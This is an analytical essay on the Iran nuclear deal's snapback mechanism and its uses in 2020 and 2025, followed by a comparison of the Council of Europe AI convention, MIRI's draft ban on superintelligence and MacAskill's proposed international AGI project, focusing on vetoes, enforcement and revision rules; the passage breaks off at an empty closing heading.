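Iran reached the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed it unanimously six days later, according to the UN's *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* reproduces the whole deal as an annex, but the two texts differ in legal force. The JCPOA describes Iran's nuclear limits as "voluntary measures", while the resolution's decisions on sanctions bind every UN member.

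Iran agreed to run at most 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. It also agreed to enrich uranium to at most 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to stockpile at most 300 kg of it. In January 2016, after IAEA inspectors had verified Iran's first steps, the UN Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions ended, and the European Union and the United States lifted many of their own sanctions.

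The restrictions had different end dates. Those in the resolution ran from October 2015, when the deal took effect, and most of Iran's own limits ran from January 2016.

| Length | End date | What would end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | October 2020 | The need for Council approval to sell Iran major weapons |
| 8 years | October 2023 | UN controls on missile technology, and UN asset freezes |
| 10 years | October 2025 | Resolution 2231 itself, including snapback and UN control of nuclear-related purchases |
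| 10 years | January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 centrifuges |
| 15 years | January 2031 | The 3.67% and 300 kg limits, and the ban on enrichment at the Fordow site |
| 20 years | January 2036 | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | January 2041 | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

These sunset clauses were the promised revision. Each restriction would lapse on its date by default, without another negotiation. At the end of the process, other states would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

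Snapback was due to expire more than five years before the limits on enrichment and stockpiles. If Iran had broken those limits in 2027, UN sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

### How snapback reverses the veto

The procedure has four steps.

1. A participating state that thinks Iran is breaking the deal complains to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers can take another 15 days, and a three-member board can give a non-binding opinion, which the Commission considers for up to five days.
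2. If the state is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". It doesn't need anyone else's consent.
3. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can stop the process before then by reporting that the problem is resolved.

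The vote in the third step follows the Council's usual rule, which requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Snapback differs only in that the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions return if the resolution fails.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the Council | Should it impose sanctions? | Should it keep sanctions lifted? |
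| Result if the Council cannot agree | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| Effect of a veto | It protects the accused state | It restores sanctions on the accused state |

Britain, for example, can give notice and then veto the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions return even if the other fourteen Council members object. Russia cannot use its veto to help Iran, because it would want the resolution to pass. Germany can also give notice, but it is not a permanent member, so to restore the sanctions it needs a permanent member to veto the resolution or at least seven Council members to withhold their votes.

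Snapback also cancels the resolution's end dates. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, and the Council can lift them only by a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. One state could therefore both punish Iran for a breach and take away the revision that the Council had promised it.

### Why Russia, China and Iran agreed

The text shows what these governments got, but not how they weighed it. Russia and China faced limited risk. Snapback could restore only sanctions that both had allowed through the Council between 2006 and 2010, and under the JCPOA the Council was to impose no new sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed, provided the business done under them complied with the deal. The resolution also states that the arrangement sets no precedent for other countries. After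 ten years, both could again protect Iran with an ordinary veto.

When Iran accepted the deal, it was already under the sanctions that snapback could restore, so in legal terms the worst result was a return to its starting position after some years of relief. Iran could also retaliate: the deal and the Security Council resolution endorsing it both note Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. That threat was credible because the deal left Iran with its scientists and with most of its surplus centrifuges in storage, whereas the Baruch Plan would have taken away the Soviet Union's route to a bomb.

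The deal offered Iran an end to the threat of restored sanctions in October 2025, when the Security Council would also declare its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue finished and remove it from its agenda. Western governments could lift sanctions in 2016 without fearing that Russia or China would stop them from restoring the sanctions before then.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would stop carrying out the deal, and he restored American sanctions. By 2020 the UN restrictions on arms sales were about to expire, and on 14 August the United States asked the Security Council to extend them indefinitely. Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) records that the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. On 20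 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a snapback notice.

Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" give notice. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, the American ambassador to the UN argued that the list was fixed and that only the Council could change it (Craft, 2020). She said the drafters could have limited the right to states "currently" taking part, and that they had thought about limits, since the word "State" excludes the European Union. She also argued that the United States had broken no legal obligation by leaving the JCPOA, because it was a non-binding political arrangement.

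Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to the Council's president to reject the notice. The United States Institute of Peace collected the main statements (USIP 2020). Britain, France and Germany said that the United States had stopped being a participant when it withdrew. Iran's ambassador argued that even a participant could not claim rights under an arrangement while violating its obligations. The ambassador also argued that the United States had skipped the dispute procedure and made no good-faith effort to resolve the matter.

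The American reading had some basis in the resolution, which names the United States and sets no condition for keeping the right. But "participant" can also mean a state that is taking part, and no court or other body had authority to choose between the two readings. The outcome therefore depended on what other governments and UN officials did. On 25 August the Council's president, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, said he could take no further action because members disagreed. The Council thus avoided a vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, which the United States could have vetoed.

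The United States declared the sanctions restored on 20 September. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres declined to carry them out because their status was uncertain. His refusal mattered because his staff support the committees and experts that monitor sanctions, as CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* explains. On paper, the right to restore sanctions required no other state's consent, but the attempt failed because almost nobody accepted that the United States was entitled to use it. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

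### The European use in 2025

The three European governments (the E3) had grounds for snapback years before they used it. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the E3 opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and extended the discussions indefinitely three weeks later.

On 8 August 2025, the E3 (2025) warned the UN that they would trigger snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted an extension. They gave notice on 28 August in the *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (E3, 2025), which states that each government was acting individually, so a successful challenge to one would not have disqualified the others. Their foreign ministers said that the E3 saw no civilian justification for Iran's highly enriched uranium and that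 the IAEA could not account for it.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that on 19 September Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. China and Russia had also drafted a six-month extension of the deal, to 18 April 2026, which Security Council Report (2025) had noted on the day of the notice. That draft failed on 26 September, also by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. France, Britain and the United States voted against both drafts, but the drafts would have failed even without their vetoes, because each received only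 four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China rejected this result with an argument similar to the one the Europeans had used in 2020. Russia's delegate called the E3 "chronic violators" and said they had no legal, political or procedural reason to use snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The charge had some basis, because in October 2023 the E3 had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's own breaches. Iran argued that the E3 had no standing and had not used the dispute procedure properly.

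The objectors' procedural argument relies on paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, which requires a complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The E3 rely on paragraph 11 of the resolution, which requires only a notice from a participating state. The European case was stronger than the American one because the E3 had never left the deal and the binding resolution does not make snapback conditional on completing the dispute process. Its weakest point was that the E3 had started that process more than five years earlier and then left it unfinished.

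This time UN officials implemented the snapback. In a later letter, the E3 (2025) pointed out that the UN's sanctions lists were back online and rejected the claim that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October. If snapback was valid, the expiry clause supports the E3, because it does not apply once the old sanctions have returned. If snapback was invalid, as Russia, China and Iran maintain, both the resolution and the Council's role ended that day.

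### Sanctions without a monitoring panel

Snapback restored asset freezes, an arms embargo and a ban on trade in missile technology. The European Union restored its own sanctions two days later. But monitoring the UN sanctions requires ordinary Security Council decisions, which Russia and China can block.

Resolution 1737 of 2006, one of those restored, had created a committee to supervise the sanctions, but the committee had no chair when the Council discussed Iran in March 2026. Russia and China objected to holding that meeting, but they could not veto a procedural decision, and it went ahead by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* summarises the debate. In April, according to diplomats, Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts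 that was to investigate violations.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again eleven to two, with two abstentions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member despite the veto. Russia's ambassador said that snapback had never happened, as the Iranian news agency Mehr News reports in *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. France said it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one governments set up after a Russian veto ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

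Reversing the veto formally restored the sanctions, but not the Council's means of checking whether states obeyed them. Two of the states whose trade matters most to Iran deny that they have to comply.

### What snapback did and did not cause

The E3 gave notice of snapback just over two months after the 12-day war between Israel and Iran ended (AFP, 2025), so snapback did not cause the fighting of 2025. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during that war.

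Snapback did not cause the main loss of inspections, which began with the June 2025 strikes. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since then, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Iran's stockpile included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, while the deal had allowed 300 kg at 3.67%. But snapback did hurt an attempt to restore access. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how to resume inspections, and after the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the arrangement no longer applied.

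Whether snapback contributed to the second war, which had begun by March 2026 and reached a stalemate by September, is harder to judge. The restored resolutions impose sanctions but do not authorise force, so snapback gave nobody a legal basis for an attack. It may have made diplomacy harder. After the vote of 26 September 2025, Araghchi said that the E3 had "buried" diplomacy, according to UNifeed's *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE* (2025), and he called negotiation with Washington a dead end. Negotiations nevertheless resumed, and China's delegate told the Council in March 2026 that the United States had joined Israel's military action before the latest nuclear talks had concluded. Snapback is only one of several possible influences on the war, which followed years of Iranian enrichment, an earlier round of bombing and failed talks.

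The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council again (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Any new sanctions would be subject to the ordinary veto.

### Did the deadline invite its use?

Both notices came shortly before an expiry date. The United States gave notice 59 days before the arms restrictions were due to end, and the E3 gave theirs 51 days before the end of resolution 2231. This timing makes sense because a state that has used snapback can no longer threaten to use it, so it does better to wait while the threat still influences Iran. That advantage disappears as the deadline approaches. The 30-day procedure meant that the E3 had to act by about 17 September. They also had reason to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, since the Council's president had helped to stop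 the American attempt in 2020 by declining to act.

The deadline explains when the E3 acted better than it explains why. By 2025, Iran's uranium had become a much greater concern, and inspectors could not see it. The E3 had offered in August to extend the deadline, which suggests that they would have preferred to keep the threat of restoring sanctions. But in September, France and Britain voted against the Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, because by then more time alone was not enough for them. Without a deadline, the E3 might have waited longer, but they would still have had the same complaints against Iran.

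### What Iran could do when the United States left

Critics of the deal's design say, almost correctly, that it had no remedy when a powerful party left. The JCPOA let Iran complain to the Joint Commission and, if that failed, stop performing its own commitments. But the deal could not make the United States lift its sanctions again or compensate Iran for them. Notifying the Security Council would have been self-defeating for Iran, because the procedure could restore only sanctions on Iran.

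From 2019 Iran used the remedy it had and abandoned most of its limits under the deal, which gave it more bargaining power but also gave the E3 grounds for snapback. The United States had faced no penalty under the deal when it stopped performing, but when Iran did the same, it became liable to sanctions that bound every UN member.

Because the United States had left the deal, the other participants refused to let it use snapback in 2020. The loss turned out to be small, because the United States still had a veto as a permanent member of the Security Council. In September 2025, it voted with France and Britain against a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the draft had won nine votes, the United States could have vetoed it and restored the sanctions, seven years after leaving the deal.

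## One AI convention and two draft treaties

The Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024 but has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, drafted it with several non-European governments. It mainly covers how public authorities and companies use AI, and it excludes defence.

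Two drafts by private researchers deal with the most powerful future systems instead. One, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would ban the development of superintelligence. The other, by the philosopher William MacAskill, would have a group of democracies, led by the United States, develop advanced AI together. The convention reserves no enforcement right for any state, mainly because it contains so little enforcement. The two drafts contain much more, and both give the United States a privileged place.

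### What the convention leaves to each government

The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party enforces the rules through its own laws and its own independent oversight body.

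The exemptions are also broad. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. Research and development is also exempt, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore train a powerful military model without applying the convention.

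Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted in SecurityWeek, objects that the duties are so broad and "fraught with caveats" that it is doubtful whether anyone can enforce them. According to the European Commission (2025), activities under the national security exemption must still respect international law and democratic institutions. But the convention gives no outside body the power to decide whether a government has claimed the exemption honestly. EU law does not fill this gap, because the EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for national security, according to a recital published by EU Monitor.

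Every party can use these exemptions, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts only five states from its ban. But governments with large military and intelligence programmes benefit most, because they have the most to exclude.

Governments also have some choice in how the convention applies to private companies. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three declarations so far. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations mainly through its AI Act. The EU can amend that act without asking the other parties,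 so it can change much of what it requires of companies while the treaty stays the same.

### How the convention can change, and who has joined

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will be able to interpret the text, monitor how governments apply it and recommend changes, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions.

Under Article 28, any party can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, must approve it, and it takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The United States, Canada and Japan have no vote in that committee, so they could not get an amendment through without European support. Once they were parties, though, each could block an amendment by not accepting it, and the old text would stay in force. The convention has no adjustment procedure, so the parties will probably develop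 it mostly through the conference's non-binding recommendations.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three member-state ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

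The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI without having to change their laws yet. Portfolio adds that signing has legal effect, since international law forbids a signatory from defeating a treaty's purpose before ratifying it. But the convention's terms are so flexible that it would be hard to show that a government had broken this duty.

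Weaker states give up little under this convention, and it contains no unequal enforcement to revise later. It shows that governments with very different AI industries can agree on a text that leaves out the hardest subjects.

### A ban that any party may enforce

MIRI's researchers have published two versions of their draft. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the same articles but puts far fewer states in charge. Both versions present the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses.

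Both drafts define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the treaty limits the computing used in training instead. It counts arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must report the training in advance and accept monitoring.
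- Above 10²⁴, training is banned, as is further training of older models above 10²³.

The ban would already have caught some models in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for its V3 model.

Governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared and monitored facilities, so that the training limits could be enforced. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a secret developer with slightly less computing power would make slow progress. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

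Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" against anyone, including a state that never joined, if it has credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the party must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

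A party can take a protective action without prior approval. The treaty's executive council reviews the action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it finds the action unjustified. As with snapback in the Iran deal, a single party can trigger enforcement, but here that means force instead of sanctions. Every party formally has this right, but few have the intelligence services and weapons to use it, and no government would lightly bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. In practice, the article therefore reserves enforcement for strong states without naming them.

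The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but most governments do not accept that this right covers a strike against a danger that is still developing. The Charter also prevails over any other treaty its members sign, so although the parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, they could not legalize an otherwise illegal attack on a state outside the treaty.

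Scher and colleagues defend the explicit wording. They argue that the treaty works only if potential violators expect a response, and that similar agreements often leave this threat unstated. Stating the threat also lets the drafters limit it and require a review. The argument is reasonable for states that join, but a state outside the treaty gets no vote on the council that judges whether an attack on it was justified.

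### Fifteen council members or two

The two versions differ most over who controls the executive council.

| | Web draft | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority | Consensus, so either can block |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
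| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the treaty's agency does not respond or ask for more time within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Changing definitions and limits | Majority of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | The council alone, by consensus |
| Regular budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

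In the web draft, the five permanent members have the privilege of never having to win an election, but they have no veto in the council. If all 15 members vote, eight can pass an ordinary decision, so the five cannot pass one alone or block one that the other ten support. They also cannot prevent a meeting by staying away, because a quorum is ten. The council could therefore order an inspection in the United States over American objections, which the UN Security Council could never do with a binding decision.

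The paper provides for no elected states. Its council can add members only if the United States and China both agree, and either country can block an inspection of its own territory. Their inspectors can stop medium-sized training runs in any other party, but a government such as France's has no matching power over the United States or China. The technical body must share everything it learns with the two governments.

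Scher and colleagues say this reflects geopolitical reality, since no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states must approve changes. They expect that other powerful states may join the council, but leave the negotiators to decide its membership. Their 2026 conference version keeps the United States and China as the initial members.

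The paper sets equal terms for the two leading powers. Each can inspect the other only with its consent, but each also gathers its own intelligence and may take protective action alone. For other states, the terms resemble a UN Charter whose Security Council has two permanent members and no elected ones.

### Revision at two speeds

In the web draft, a majority of the council can change definitions and methods, including the computing limits, the size of chip groups that need monitoring, and the list of forbidden research. The head of the agency can change these three immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. These changes are like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which need a double majority. The draft's changes are much easier to pass, because eight council members could tighten the AI limits for the whole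 world.

Amendments are much harder. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, any party can propose one, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, a party that has not responded after 90 days counts as having accepted it. That would prevent slow legislatures from delaying an amendment for years, but a single objection would still defeat it. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require every party to consent to an amendment.

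A council majority can change the web draft's most important limit, the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and nothing in the text says that the ceiling can only go down. The draft's commentary says the strict amendment rule protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but the rule does not protect this one. Eight governments under pressure from their own AI companies could raise the ceiling without changing the treaty's stated purpose. The drafters could prevent this by requiring a simple majority to tighten the limits and a larger one to loosen them.

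The paper protects the ceiling better, because the United States or China can veto any change. But either can also block a necessary tightening, leaving the existing ceiling in place, and such a deadlock would steadily weaken the treaty if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If the ban on research failed to slow this trend, after three years developers would need only about 3.7 × 10²² operations to do what had previously taken 10²⁴.

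In the paper, the United States and China can rewrite the agreement for everyone, while other states can only recommend amendments, which the council doesn't have to adopt. Both versions provide for a review conference every three years, which can discuss the treaty but cannot change it on its own.

Neither version sets a date for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions in their discussion, but not in the treaty text, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and strong controls on misuse. A country that accepts the ban now in the hope of developing advanced AI later has no promise that it will be allowed to.

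### The price of leaving

A party can leave either version on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It can still face protective actions after it leaves.

By comparison, a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and the treaty's text doesn't require it to surrender its reactors. MIRI's drafters cite North Korea's withdrawal as an example of this weakness, and want to prevent states from joining, collecting the benefits and then racing ahead.

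The clause solves that problem in a way that makes the commitment problem worse for weaker members. A state that must give up its chips when it leaves has a very poor alternative to staying, so the council has less reason to listen to it. A cautious government would therefore want its voting rights and any conditions for lifting the ban settled before it signed.

The United States and China accept the same clause, but it is unclear who would enforce it against them. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions stronger methods that the drafts do not include, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission.

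### Objections to the ban

Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will to agree to their plan. They think leaders would agree if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They also propose a staged route that starts with sharing information, so the plan could be of some use today. But they do not explain how the stages would avoid the problem that made the Baruch Plan fail, which was that the weaker side had to reveal its assets early.

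Others worry that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The paper concedes that this could happen but argues that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence arrives soon, but it does less to address the risk that two governments would use the council's information and vetoes for their own advantage during a halt that might last decades.

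A shorter pause would have fewer drawbacks, but the paper argues that five years might not be enough, even if it reduced the risk substantially, and that leaders could end a long halt early if they came to think a short one was acceptable. Under the paper's amendment rule, those leaders would be the leaders of the United States and China.

### MacAskill's joint project

MacAskill takes the opposite view on whether to build the technology. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the satellite venture that began under American control. It would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan a work in progress and says many details are surely wrong.

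The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries could buy in later. China is not a founder because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to include it. He would still encourage China to join, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier.

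Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it, and would have to show that the model could not automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times MIRI's. Outsiders that stayed below it would count as countries "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy the most advanced chips, so even outsiders in good standing would have to do without them.

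### What 52% of the equity controls

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), amending the treaty and enforcing it. The other countries could hold at most 48% of the vote, so the United States would have a veto over any amendment and over any enforcement action against itself.

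The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States much in the other direction either. Votes are proportional to equity, but some equity carries no votes. If the drafters count only voting equity, the American share is larger than 52%.

| Equity that can vote | Total | American share of the votes | Could the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |
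| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that buy all 23% | 90% | 57.8% | No |
| All equity | 100% | 52.0% | No |

If votes came only from founders and buyers, the United States would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points of equity on sale. If companies bought most of that equity, the United States would never lose its majority. The drafters could remove the problem by requiring two-thirds of all equity, but then votes that nobody can cast would make every major decision harder to pass.

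The main proposal has a better safeguard because it also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others. Intelsat's members removed the American veto in 1971 partly by counting members as well as shares. But MacAskill's draft treaty text, in the appendix, leaves out this requirement. It also omits the shutdown switches and the divided weights, his two main protections against an American takeover.

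### Could the United States take control anyway?

Suppose negotiators put all the safeguards into the treaty and the project then succeeds. A new model that runs partly in American data centres meets the definition of AGI, and a US president decides to keep it.

The other members could not vote to stop this, because enforcement is a major decision and the United States can block it. The president might also have prepared the move legally, since staffing and guarding the data centres are not on the list of major decisions and the American majority could decide both.

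The first physical obstacle would be the shutdown switches, which would let leaders of all the founding members turn off the project's data centres. If a switch needs to receive a signal to turn the machines off, soldiers in control of the building can cut the connection first. A system that keeps running only while several countries renew their permission is much safer, because cutting the connection stops the machines. Even then, engineers with months of physical access might replace the locks that enforce this. Scher and colleagues, who want similar controls, say that remote methods of verifying chips are at an early stage.

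The switches also create a risk for the project. If any one founder could use them, that founder could halt everyone's work during an unrelated quarrel, but if six founders had to agree, they might not decide in time.

To protect the model itself, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would work well against the theft of a stored copy, but less well for a model in use, because a computer ordinarily needs the decrypted weights to run or train it. Unless special hardware hid the weights even from the people operating the machines, a usable copy would exist in the American data centres whenever the model ran there. MacAskill includes this safeguard only "if technically feasible".

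Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, so the United States could not seize all of it. But MacAskill wants training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If computing power grew in proportion, the American half alone would be 1.5 to 5 times what the largest developer would otherwise have had. The company that built the model would probably be American too (he names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples), and its engineers could train a replacement.

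The other founders' only remaining leverage would be the supply chain. The Netherlands could stop exporting the machines that make advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold other equipment. This would hurt the United States over several years, but its existing chips would keep working. If AGI speeds up research as much as MacAskill thinks possible, the harm would come far too late.

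The safeguards would therefore probably slow a takeover and make it visible, and they might deter a government that was divided about it. They would be unlikely to stop a determined government that already had a working model on its territory. They also weaken when they are most needed. Before AGI, the United States needs its partners' money, chips and talent, but afterwards it may need none of them. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Negotiators could strengthen the safeguards by requiring permission that several countries must keep renewing, and by keeping a smaller share of the computing in the United States, but each change would also make the United States less willing to join.

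### Definitive terms by 2045

MacAskill calls his treaty an interim arrangement. Definitive terms would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner.

The clause is weaker than Intelsat's because it does not require any government to call a conference and has no rule for what happens if negotiations fail. It sets no end date for the interim terms, so they would probably continue, and the United States could veto any replacement. A rule ending the treaty if negotiations failed would not help the other members much, because half the data centres would still be on US soil.

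The starting date is also open to dispute. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI. Appointing that committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could choose its members and delay the announcement. The fixed date of 2045 would limit the delay, but that is almost two decades away.

The greatest weakness is the timing of the renegotiation. Intelsat's members renegotiated while European technology was catching up. Here, renegotiation could come as late as five years after AGI, the event most likely to make the leading state independent of its partners. If the first review came before AGI, perhaps when models reached an agreed level of ability, the other founders would still have something to withhold.

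### MacAskill's answers

MacAskill concedes that a group of nine rich countries is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, because he thinks the United States would otherwise probably dominate AGI alone. If he is right, even imperfect safeguards leave the other founders better off, and they risk losing all influence if they refuse. The argument depends on how badly they would do outside the agreement. The Netherlands and Japan control equipment that the United States needs now, so they could hold out for more than a small share of 15%. MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before talks begin, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

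He gives several reasons for the United States to accept limits. It would share the costs, secure its supply of chips and recruit people who might not work for a purely American project. The other members could also threaten to withhold equipment or build a rival system. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan limits the United States so little. Such weak limits make American consent easier to imagine, but they also give the other members less protection.

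He worries mainly about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and he is not confident that a joint project would be better than well-regulated private companies. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have a more basic objection to any such project. They argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever is in charge, so sharing control of its development does not remove the danger. MacAskill answers that a project without close rivals could afford to slow down, and that even pauses of a few months at the critical stage could be hugely valuable. Under his voting rules, the United States would normally decide whether to pause.

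## Choosing the terms of an AI agreement

By late 2026, governments were discussing much less than either private draft proposed. The United States and China, whose consent any strict limit on advanced AI would need, had agreed to talk about the technology and warn each other of serious incidents. Anyone who wants binding rules later has to decide what triggers a review of those rules, what happens if the review fails, who can block a change, and which limits can change without a new ratification.

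### The diplomacy of late 2026

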